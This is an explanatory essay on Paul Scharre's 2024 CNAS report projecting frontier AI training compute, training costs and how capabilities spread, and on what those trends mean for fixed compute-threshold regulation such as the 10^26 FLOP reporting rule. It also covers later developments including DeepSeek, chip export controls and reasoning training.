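# Paul Scharre's "Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation": the 2024 CNAS report on compute thresholds

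## What the report is and the terms it uses

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, by Paul Scharre, projects how much computing power developers will use to train the most capable AI models over the next ten to fifteen years. It also estimates how quickly other developers will be able to match those models at lower cost, and considers how both trends affect rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 13 March 2024. Most of its fifty-odd pages are projections and supporting notes, and the policy argument is short and fairly general.

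Scharre was CNAS's executive vice president and director of studies when the report came out. He came to AI from defense, having served in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under Presidents Bush and Obama. There he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It takes no institutional positions, so the report's conclusions are Scharre's own.

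Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization whose focus areas include potential risks from advanced AI, funded the report. Good Ventures' page *Center for a New American Security* lists a three-year grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 for work on AI policy and governance, dated July 2022 and made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures also lists a follow-up grant of $8,324,325. The funder was already worried about advanced AI, but this matters less here than it would for pure advocacy, because the report's projections are arithmetic on stated inputs and anyone can redo them.

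Scharre writes that the analysis relies on Epoch, a research group that collects statistics on AI models and the hardware behind them. Epoch supplied the estimates of what it took to train GPT-4 (the OpenAI model used as the starting point throughout), how fast training runs have grown, and how fast chips have improved. Epoch researchers also commented on the drafts. The study largely applies one group's numbers to a policy question, so a mistake in those numbers would carry over into the results.

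### The main claims

Scharre projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could be training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) with about 1,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Better training methods would bring the effective increase to about a million times. Private companies could do this without government funding or a breakthrough in chip design. Rising costs would leave only a handful of firms at the frontier. But any given level of capability would become cheap to reproduce within a few years, and cutting a country off from new chips would delay that country by only a few more years. Scharre concludes that governments should build a regulatory framework before harm appears, because if they wait for concrete harm, they will almost certainly act too late.

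Scharre stresses that these projections are not predictions. They show what would happen if past trends continued, and some variants assume that spending slows or chips stop improving.

CNAS's publicity was less careful than the report. The headline of its press release (CNAS, 2024) described models as "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030", which drops the early 2030s from the report's range and treats growth in training inputs as equal growth in ability. The two are related but not proportional. The scaling research Scharre cites finds that a model's errors fall smoothly as training grows, not that a million times the input gives a million times the ability. Scharre also blurs this distinction near the end of the report, where he refers to a system with "one million times the performance of GPT-4", though he declines to predict what such a system could do.

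### Training compute and effective compute

"Compute" is short for computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means floating-point operations *per second* and measures a chip's speed, which can be multiplied by time to get compute.

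The total number of operations depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, how much of their speed the developer manages to use, and how long the run lasts. Leaked details suggest that GPT-4 was trained on roughly 25,000 chips. If each chip did 10^14 useful operations a second, a round number assumed for illustration, together they would do 2.5 × 10^18 a second. A run of about 97 days would then come to 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. That estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25.

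Scharre's cost figures cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that run cost $50 million for GPT-4, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of $100 million, which may include earlier experiments. Training compute also leaves out whatever developers do with a model after training, though Scharre notes that better prompting, or linking several models together, can add capability at that stage.

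Why does training compute grow? Developers spend more, and each dollar buys more computation because chips improve. Scharre writes this as a product:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar

Each "growth" here is a multiple, so if spending triples and a dollar buys twice as much computation, training compute rises sixfold. Longer training runs have no separate term because using the same chips for longer already increases spending. Few developers publish what they spend, so Scharre takes the measured growth in compute, removes the part that better chips explain, and treats the remainder as growth in spending.

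Better chips are only part of the story, because researchers also find better ways of training. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in compute itself:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

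The base year is 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. A model's effective compute is therefore the number of operations a developer using 2022 methods would have needed to match its performance.

The example below uses Scharre's projection for the first two years. Its hardware and algorithm multiples follow from his assumed doubling times of 2.1 years for computation per dollar and 8.4 months for algorithmic efficiency.

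| Quantity | 2022 (GPT-4) | 2024 (projected) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final training run | $50 million | $280 million | 5.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | about 11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Effective compute (2022 FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | about 80 |

Spending and hardware together account for the elevenfold rise in training compute. Multiplying that by the gain from better methods gives a rise of about 80-fold in effective compute. The projected 2024 model uses 2.3 × 10^26 actual operations but performs like one trained with 1.6 × 10^27 operations using 2022 methods.

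The same factor of 7.2 also reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, an effect central to much of the study. A developer in 2024 who only wants to match GPT-4 needs about a seventh of the original operations, or roughly 2.9 × 10^24, and each operation costs about half as much as before. Algorithmic progress lets the few developers who can pay for the largest runs build more capable models, while making older frontier capabilities cheaper for everyone else. This is how Scharre can consistently project both an oligopoly at the frontier and the rapid spread of existing capabilities. That spread depends on the better methods becoming public, and Scharre points out that leading laboratories had begun to withhold details of their most advanced models.

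A developer can count training compute, at least approximately, from its own records, but effective compute can only be estimated, because it depends on how fast methods improve. Scharre takes the rate of improvement from a then unpublished paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months for the doubling time. Over two years, the shortest doubling time gives a gain of about 23 times and the longest about 3.6 times, so the "80 times GPT-4" in the table could be anything from about 40 to about 250 times on this uncertainty alone. A regulator can base a legal duty on the number of operations performed and expect companies to know whether they have crossed the threshold, which would be much harder with effective compute.

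### The reporting rule of October 2023

A rule of that kind was already in force when Scharre wrote. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by capability, as large, broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

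It is difficult to know before training whether a model will meet such a definition, so the order also used a compute threshold. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point or integer (whole-number) operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The Secretary was to define the conditions and update them regularly, so the Commerce Department could change the initial 10^26 threshold without a new presidential order.

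The general threshold was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, though that estimate is uncertain and the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 9. According to Scharre, the administration chose the number because it was above every publicly known model, not because anyone had evidence of danger at that level. In March 2024, the capabilities of a model that size were "entirely unknown".

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run and alter it), how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Separately, anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations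 per second and fast enough internal networking had to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at full speed, though no real cluster achieves that.

Section 4.2 required companies to notify the government, but it did not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it did not give the Commerce Department the power to refuse. A licensing rule would do both, by making the activity unlawful until the government approves it.

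President Trump ended the reporting rule on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked Biden's order in *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). In a further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The federal government has since moved toward voluntary review of new models, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as stopping short of formal licensing. The threshold Scharre analyzed is therefore gone from federal policy, but his analysis applies to any rule that sets a threshold at a fixed number of operations.

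### What Scharre recommends

Scharre's central recommendation is that policymakers begin building a framework now for systems far beyond GPT-4. His reasons depend little on the exact growth rates. Policy moves more slowly than AI, and nobody can reliably predict how well a new model will do at a specific task. Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, other people can copy them and remove the safeguards, so a government that discovers the danger afterwards has no practical way to recall the model.

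This is an argument for preparing without knowing whether future models will be dangerous, and it is only as strong as the premise that some of them may be seriously dangerous. The projections show that very large training runs are affordable, but they cannot establish that premise. Scharre leaves open whether models at the 10^26 level, or their cheaper successors, would be harmful at all.

Scharre considers compute a promising place to regulate because nobody can train a frontier model without huge amounts of it. He mentions export controls on chips and "know-your-customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to check who is renting their machines. But algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so controls on chips slow the spread of capabilities without stopping it. He therefore wants rules on trained models as well as on hardware, such as export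 controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

Scharre does not draft a law or propose a new agency, and he does not say which officials would enforce controls on models or at what number of operations those controls should begin. He gives reasons to raise, lower or keep the reporting threshold, but does not choose among these options. He also says explicitly that he is not trying to settle how to keep models accessible for good uses while restricting them for harmful ones, a question any detailed scheme would have to answer first.

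The report does not include a licensing scheme either. It mentions licensing only as an idea that others had proposed, including researchers at AI companies and at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. Scharre called for licensing himself six months later, in an essay for TIME.

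## The projections for computing power, cost and the spread of capabilities

Scharre's projections start from a cost of $50 million and assume that the compute used to train the largest models doubles every 7.0 months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. They also assume that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years (1.4-fold a year) and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months (2.7-fold a year).

To work out the growth in spending, Scharre converts the first and last of these doubling times to orders of magnitude a year and subtracts, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten and a doubling is 0.301 of one:

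- growth in training compute: 0.301 ÷ (7.0/12) = 0.516
- growth in computation per dollar: 0.301 ÷ 2.1 = 0.143
- growth in spending: 0.516 − 0.143 = 0.373

The cost of the largest run therefore rises by a factor of 10^0.373, or about 2.4, each year, doubling every 9.7 months.

### Three scenarios

The simplest projection carries these rates forward unchanged. A second assumes that spending growth slows, and a third assumes that chips also stop improving. Costs are for the final training run, in 2022 dollars, and the computing figures for the second projection are derived from the stated rates.

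| Scenario | Cost in 2027 | Cost in 2030 | Training compute in 2030 (GPT-4 = 1) | Effective compute in 2030 (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | 13,000 | 40 million |
| Spending growth tapers | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | about 1,200 | about 3 million |
| Spending tapers, chip progress ends around 2031 | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | 900 | 3 million |

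The first scenario cannot last, because the cost of a training run would reach $600 billion in 2033 and $8 trillion in 2036, about a third of the US economy. Scharre assumes that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it, based on what such companies already spent on equipment and speculative research. In the first scenario, costs pass that level in the late 2020s.

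In the tapered version, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months every year. After *t* years it is 9.7 + 1.5*t* months, and cost has doubled 8 × ln(1 + 1.5*t*/9.7) times. Over eight years that makes 6.4 doublings, an 87-fold rise, which brings the cost of a training run to $4.3 billion in 2030. Scharre calls the 1.5 months arbitrary. The 2030 run would cost $16 billion with 0.5 months and $2 billion with 2.5 months. The taper has much less effect on the date at which developers reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, which moves from 2028 to 2030.

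The assumption that chips will stop improving has slightly more support. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had argued that this would happen between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a silicon atom. As an illustration, Scharre assumes that progress slows from 2027 and stops by 2035, which leaves chips about as advanced as if progress had stopped abruptly in 2031.

That limit has little effect by 2030, but by 2036 both it and growth in algorithmic efficiency matter. In the third scenario, a 2036 model uses 10,000 times GPT-4's compute but has 10 billion times its effective compute. The remaining factor of a million comes from twenty doublings of algorithmic efficiency in fourteen years. The long-range figures for effective compute therefore rest mostly on the assumption that one rate, measured on past language models, will hold until 2036. Scharre concedes that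 it may not. If compute became scarce, researchers might work harder on algorithms, or they might find fewer improvements if the earlier ones depended on having ever more compute for experiments.

The error ranges widen quickly because a mistake in a growth rate compounds. The 95 percent range for the cost doubling time is 7.3 to 13.5 months, which gives a cost between $170 million and $490 million in 2024 and between $7 billion and $450 billion in 2030. Uncertainty about GPT-4's own cost matters far less, because a different starting figure only changes the later ones in proportion. The projected dates also vary less than the amounts. Across the whole range for compute growth, the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP between 2027 and 2029. These ranges cover uncertainty about past growth rates but not the possibility that the trend breaks.

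### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The same rates give the cost of matching GPT-4 after *t* years, with both doubling times in years:

cost = $50 million ÷ (2^(*t*/0.7) × 2^(*t*/2.1))

The cost falls by a factor of 14 after two years, to about $4 million in 2024, and by a factor of 197 after four years, to about $250,000 in 2026. The cost of matching far more expensive models also falls. A model that costs about $10 billion in 2028 would cost $160 million to match in 2031 and $10 million in 2033.

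Over five years, algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 141 and chips by a factor of 5.2, a combined fall of about 735-fold. Scharre rounds this to 1,000-fold, which would leave the cost at 0.1 percent of the original. At his rates, a thousandfold fall takes about five years and three months, so the rounding makes little difference. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters much more, since its 95 percent range gives a five-year fall of anywhere from about 130-fold to about 13,000-fold.

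Lower cost is only one way for a capability to spread. Scharre notes that an open equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took 35 months to appear. The delay was 14 months for OpenAI's GPT-3 and seven for GPT-3.5. The projected cost of matching a model falls by only about half in seven months, so the short delay for GPT-3.5 must be partly due to organizations that could already afford the training and chose to give the result away.

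### Developers cut off from new chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rule a year later. Officials said they would keep the technical threshold fixed as chips elsewhere improved. Scharre asks what would happen if the controls worked perfectly and nobody ever loosened them.

Scharre freezes the restricted developer's hardware at 2020, when Nvidia released its A100 chip, and lets everyone else's improve at the usual rate. The restricted developer's costs are then higher by a factor of 2^((year − 2020)/2.1), which is nearly four in 2024, five in 2025 and ten in 2027. (Two of the report's captions date the freeze to 2022, but the printed costs fit only 2020.) Scharre acknowledges two simplifications. The projection is a worst case in assuming that China's own chipmakers make no progress, but it is generous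 in assuming that the restricted developer can buy any number of old chips and link them together without difficulty.

This developer still gets better algorithms, which on these numbers improve three times as fast as chips. The time it needs to match a frontier model at its original price is therefore a third of the number of years from 2020 to the model's release. That is two years for a 2026 model and about two years and eight months for a 2028 model, which fits Scharre's conclusion that restricted developers would trail by two to three years. But the lag grows by four months every year, so that estimate holds only for the 2020s. For a 2035 model, the lag would be five years.

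Some of the report's worked examples also understate the cost of catching up. Scharre writes that a 2026 model costing a restricted developer over $10 billion would cost about $50 million by 2030 through algorithmic progress alone. But four years of algorithmic progress at his rate would cut the cost by a factor of 52, to roughly $200 million. Reaching $50 million takes the full factor of 197, which includes gains from better chips that this developer cannot buy. The same error affects his 2028 example, where the 2032 cost should be about $2.3 billion, not $600 million.

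### Compute and cost since 2024

On the straight trend, a developer would have crossed 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, about a year before one did. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, also from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

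Only estimates are available for 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* puts both Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10^27 operations. The calculation starts from 300 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second. Three months at 40 percent of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

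| | Past trends continue | Spending growth tapers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, 2025 (FLOP) | 7.4 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Largest run, 2026 (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | about 10^27 (estimate) |
| Cost of the largest run, 2026 (GPT-4 = 1) | 31 | 14 | about 10 |

The cost in the last row comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data up to July 2026. The cost of the most expensive known run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, while the straight trend projected $1.5 billion. The data cover only some models, and a secret run could have cost more. On the available data, the tapered projection has done well, and better than could be expected of an arbitrary assumption.

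In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of frontier training compute at five times a year since 2020, well above Scharre's 3.3. The difference lies largely in the starting point. Scharre projects from GPT-4, which used about ten times as much compute as was typical of large models at the time. Starting ten times lower and growing fivefold a year also leads to about 1.3 × 10^27 in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* likewise treats 10^27 as roughly what the longer trend would predict.

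Training compute did not grow smoothly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and the response was disappointment. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone if OpenAI had kept up the pace of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI instead used less compute than before and focused on improving the model after initial training. A leading model could also cost far less than Scharre's figure of $650 million for the frontier in 2025. Anthropic said, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

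Lack of money does not explain the shortfall. Scharre's ceiling of tens of billions of dollars a year has proved too low for the largest companies. When the report came out, Meta planned capital spending of $30 billion to $35 billion for 2024, and in 2025 it spent about $72 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Most of this money pays for experiments, serving customers and other things besides one final run. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year in which its flagship's final run shrank. The taper got the cost of the largest run about right but for the wrong reason, because companies found other uses for the money rather than approaching the limit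 of what they could pay.

Training runs could still return to the steeper path. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, already under discussion for 2030, would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That range includes both the constrained (1.9 × 10^28) and straight (2.8 × 10^29) projections for 2030. However, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

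### How fast algorithms improved

Scharre's 2.7-fold yearly gain now looks low, though the evidence is poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when training after the initial stage is included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a higher figure. It tracks the smallest training run that reaches each level of capability and finds that the compute required halves about every two months.

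These estimates rest on few data points. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach top scores on the benchmarks that would allow comparison over many years. The Epoch AI essay accepts that one criticism could mean that progress was up to nine times slower than an earlier paper by the same author had found.

The essay raises further problems for Scharre's method because much of the gain may come from better training data, often text written by other models, rather than from better algorithms. This helps a follower more than a leader, since a follower can learn from a stronger model's output. It is also relevant to a limit that Scharre discussed but left out of his projections, the supply of high-quality text. He cited an estimate that developers would use it up before 2026, but expected them to find or make more, as they have.

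The other problem is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Scharre uses the same rate for gains at the frontier and for savings to those who copy old models. If the gains depend on scale, the leaders would benefit more than someone training a small model, and old capabilities would become cheap more slowly than new ones arrive. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, so nobody knows how far this holds for models trained with ten million times as much compute.

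Scharre's rates imply that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls 3.7-fold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Neither figure can be used to check the other, because the price of using a model also depends on competition and on how efficiently a company runs it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributes only about a threefold yearly fall in the cost of using a model to algorithms.

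### DeepSeek and the chip controls

DeepSeek's V3 model provided the closest thing to a test of the proliferation forecast. In December 2024 the Chinese company reported that V3's final training run had cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. Scharre had projected that matching GPT-4 in 2024 would cost $4 million with the newest chips, or $7 million through better algorithms alone. V3's published design implies that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, compared with the 2.9 × 10^24 that his rates give. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so the cost of matching GPT-4 had probably fallen further than he projected.

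The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's model covers only the final training run, though many people read it as the cost of building the model from nothing. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Scharre's figures also cover only the final run, so the comparison is fair, but neither number includes everything a newcomer would have to pay for.

DeepSeek's example provides less evidence about the restricted case, because the company trained V3 on a much newer chip than the A100, the point where progress stops in the projection. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China and could sell there until the October 2023 rules.

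The threshold also changed. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rules. The US government stopped its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip that went on sale in 2024. If a restricted developer could buy 2024 chips freely, its cost penalty in 2027 would be about 2.7-fold instead of tenfold.

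Chinese developers may have more trouble getting enough chips than paying for them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, so Horinger is equivalent to roughly 100,000. Scharre's projection treats the chip controls as a higher price, so it doesn't account for this kind of shortage. A company can match an old frontier model with a modest cluster, as DeepSeek did, and still lack the chips to build the next one or serve it to many users.

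### A million times more powerful

Below its headline, the CNAS press release described a millionfold rise in effective computing power by 2030. That date is reasonable, since the most constrained scenario reaches 3 million times the effective computing power used for GPT-4. Scaling research allows a rough estimate of how much such a rise would improve a model's performance.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training compute rises. They found that when model size and the amount of data are well chosen, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A millionfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss to about half, since (10^6)^−0.05 ≈ 0.5. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues later added a floor below which loss cannot fall, because some of what people write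 is unpredictable. This makes the improvement even smaller.

Halving the error could still matter a great deal. A small fall in loss can take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably, and Scharre cites evidence that average benchmark scores follow an S-curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Equal gains on the index go with repeated multiplication of the inputs, and the index has no natural zero, so even a very large gain could not be expressed as "a million times" the ability of GPT-4.

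## What happens to a fixed compute threshold as training gets cheaper

As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a training run that reaches a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Better algorithms also let developers train new models below the threshold that match earlier models trained above it.

Scharre puts a price on each effect. The first 10^26 FLOP run, in early 2024 on his trend, would cost about $155 million. If *t* is the number of years since then:

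- cost of a 10^26 FLOP run = $155 million ÷ 2^(*t*/2.1)
- cost of matching the 2024 model = $155 million ÷ (2^(*t*/2.1) × 2^(*t*/0.7))

The first formula accounts only for better chips and gives a cost of $30 million in 2029. The second also accounts for better algorithms, so its cost estimate falls much faster, to about $10 million in 2026 and under $1 million in 2028.

Scharre slightly overstates the gain when he writes that a 10^24 FLOP model in 2028 will perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model in 2024. That would be a hundredfold gain in four years, but his own rate gives a 52-fold gain, so the 2028 model would need about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A hundredfold gain would take about four years and eight months at that rate. Later on the same page, he rounds this to five years. The overstatement is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate, whose 95 percent range gives a gain of 13-fold to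 530-fold over four years.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms call for different responses. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that cheaper chips let more developers afford a 10^26 FLOP model but don't change what it can do. A regulator who raises the threshold for that reason reduces the work for itself and for smaller companies, but accepts more risk. Better algorithms make a model trained with the same compute more capable. At Scharre's rate, a 10^26 FLOP model in 2028 would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP using 2024 methods. The models covered by a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year, and so do those just below it.

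### Lowering, raising or keeping the threshold

Two of the three responses Scharre describes depend on how dangerous models trained with 10^26 FLOP turn out to be. If they help people develop biological weapons, for example, a government that wanted to keep covering that level of capability would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. If they turn out to be harmless, or society learns to protect itself against them, the government might care only about the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet. It would then raise the threshold as training runs grew.

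Keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP would cover anyone trying to match a 2028 frontier model until about 2033, even though it would look too low for the newest models in 2028. Scharre expects frontier models to reach 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and algorithmic improvements would then take about five years to cut the compute needed to match them a hundredfold, to 10^26.

At Scharre's rates, the three aims lead to very different thresholds within four years:

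| Aim | Threshold in 2028 (FLOP) | Cost of a run that size in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep covering the capability of a 2024 model at 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^24 | under $1 million |
| Cover later copies of 2028 frontier models | 10^26 | about $40 million |
| Cover only the newest models | about 10^28 | about $4 billion |

The highest of these thresholds is about 5,000 times the lowest, so no single threshold can meet all three aims. Lowering the threshold covers developers who spend less than $1 million on a run, and raising it exempts the copies that the fixed threshold would cover. A government could set different thresholds for different duties, but Scharre considers only a single threshold.

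Scharre makes a case for keeping the threshold at 10^26 without endorsing it, but the case has problems. He expects the rule to affect few developers because a 10^26 FLOP run will still cost tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s. But the threshold would have to keep working until about 2033, when the run would cost about $8 million at his own rate of cost decline. A fixed threshold also could slow the spread of capabilities only if it triggered something stronger than a duty to report, such as a ban on releasing model weights, which Scharre mentions only as a hypothetical.

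The conflict comes from an ambiguity in the word "frontier", which CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had discussed in workshops in 2023. In their summary, Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above some fixed level of risk. The first group changes as the field advances, while the second keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought regulation should start with the first group, because governments most needed to understand what was coming. That favors raising the threshold, but another rule would then have to cover older capabilities.

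### The case for using compute as a trigger

Harm comes from what a model can do, and compute is only an input, as Scharre acknowledges. His argument for using it anyway rests on four premises:

- Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.
- Developers can measure compute in advance.
- Compute tracks capability well enough to show which models deserve attention.
- The rule affects few developers, because large runs are expensive.

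Few people dispute that capabilities are hard to predict. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, critics of compute thresholds, think they are hard to establish even during training. In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they add that nobody has found that models above 10^26 FLOP are especially likely to be catastrophic. Relying on compute to predict capabilities may seem odd if they are so unpredictable.

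Defenders reply that a compute threshold only has to identify which models to examine. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the government and test it, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer can drop any precautions it took in the meantime. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and that startups would find the tests hardest to afford.

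Compute is also easier to know in advance than most alternatives. Developers budget for it before training, and cloud companies can check how much a customer used. It is harder to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice if it restarts from an earlier point, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. The total can also leave out large amounts of compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and current rules typically don't count the teacher's training. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

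Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. That reasoning is fair for failed runs, which might change a total by a modest percentage, but not for distillation, where the uncounted compute can be many times the counted compute. Strict duties also encourage developers to count compute in ways that keep them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare the problem to US banking, where people split up payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

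The most damaging objection is that compute no longer tracks capability as well as it did. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, initial training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers have since added reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems step by step. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same base model. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77 and 95 percent. The reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training, and Epoch AI thinks using that compute for more initial training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer when answering.

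Compute used to answer questions doesn't count as training. A developer can run a model many times on one question and choose the best answer, or give it tools such as web search. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI attached a duty to compute used after training. Scharre anticipated the problem when he remarked on capability added after training, but he did not adjust the threshold analysis for it.

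Heim and Koessler underestimated this change. In 2024 they recommended counting only initial training, since later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total, and they doubted that later improvements would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Transformer's essay suggested also counting reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training, or even the compute used to run a model. Counting reasoning training is sensible, and it matters more as developers do more of it. But an operation used for reasoning training can add far more capability than one used for initial training, so a simple total is still misleading. Epoch AI notes that regulators could manage by updating the threshold if only the algorithms for initial training were improving. Updating it doesn't solve the problem when the mix of training methods is also changing.

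Epoch AI still thinks new frontier capabilities will probably appear first where developers spend the most compute. This is the best remaining argument for using compute as a filter, though GPT-5 was an exception because its training run was smaller. Later defenders therefore claim less for thresholds than Scharre did. Ansari calls them necessary but not sufficient. A study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), proposes reviewing and adjusting thresholds regularly. It would also have developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to initial training, which preserves the main advantage of compute, that it is known early.

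### How many models a threshold would cover

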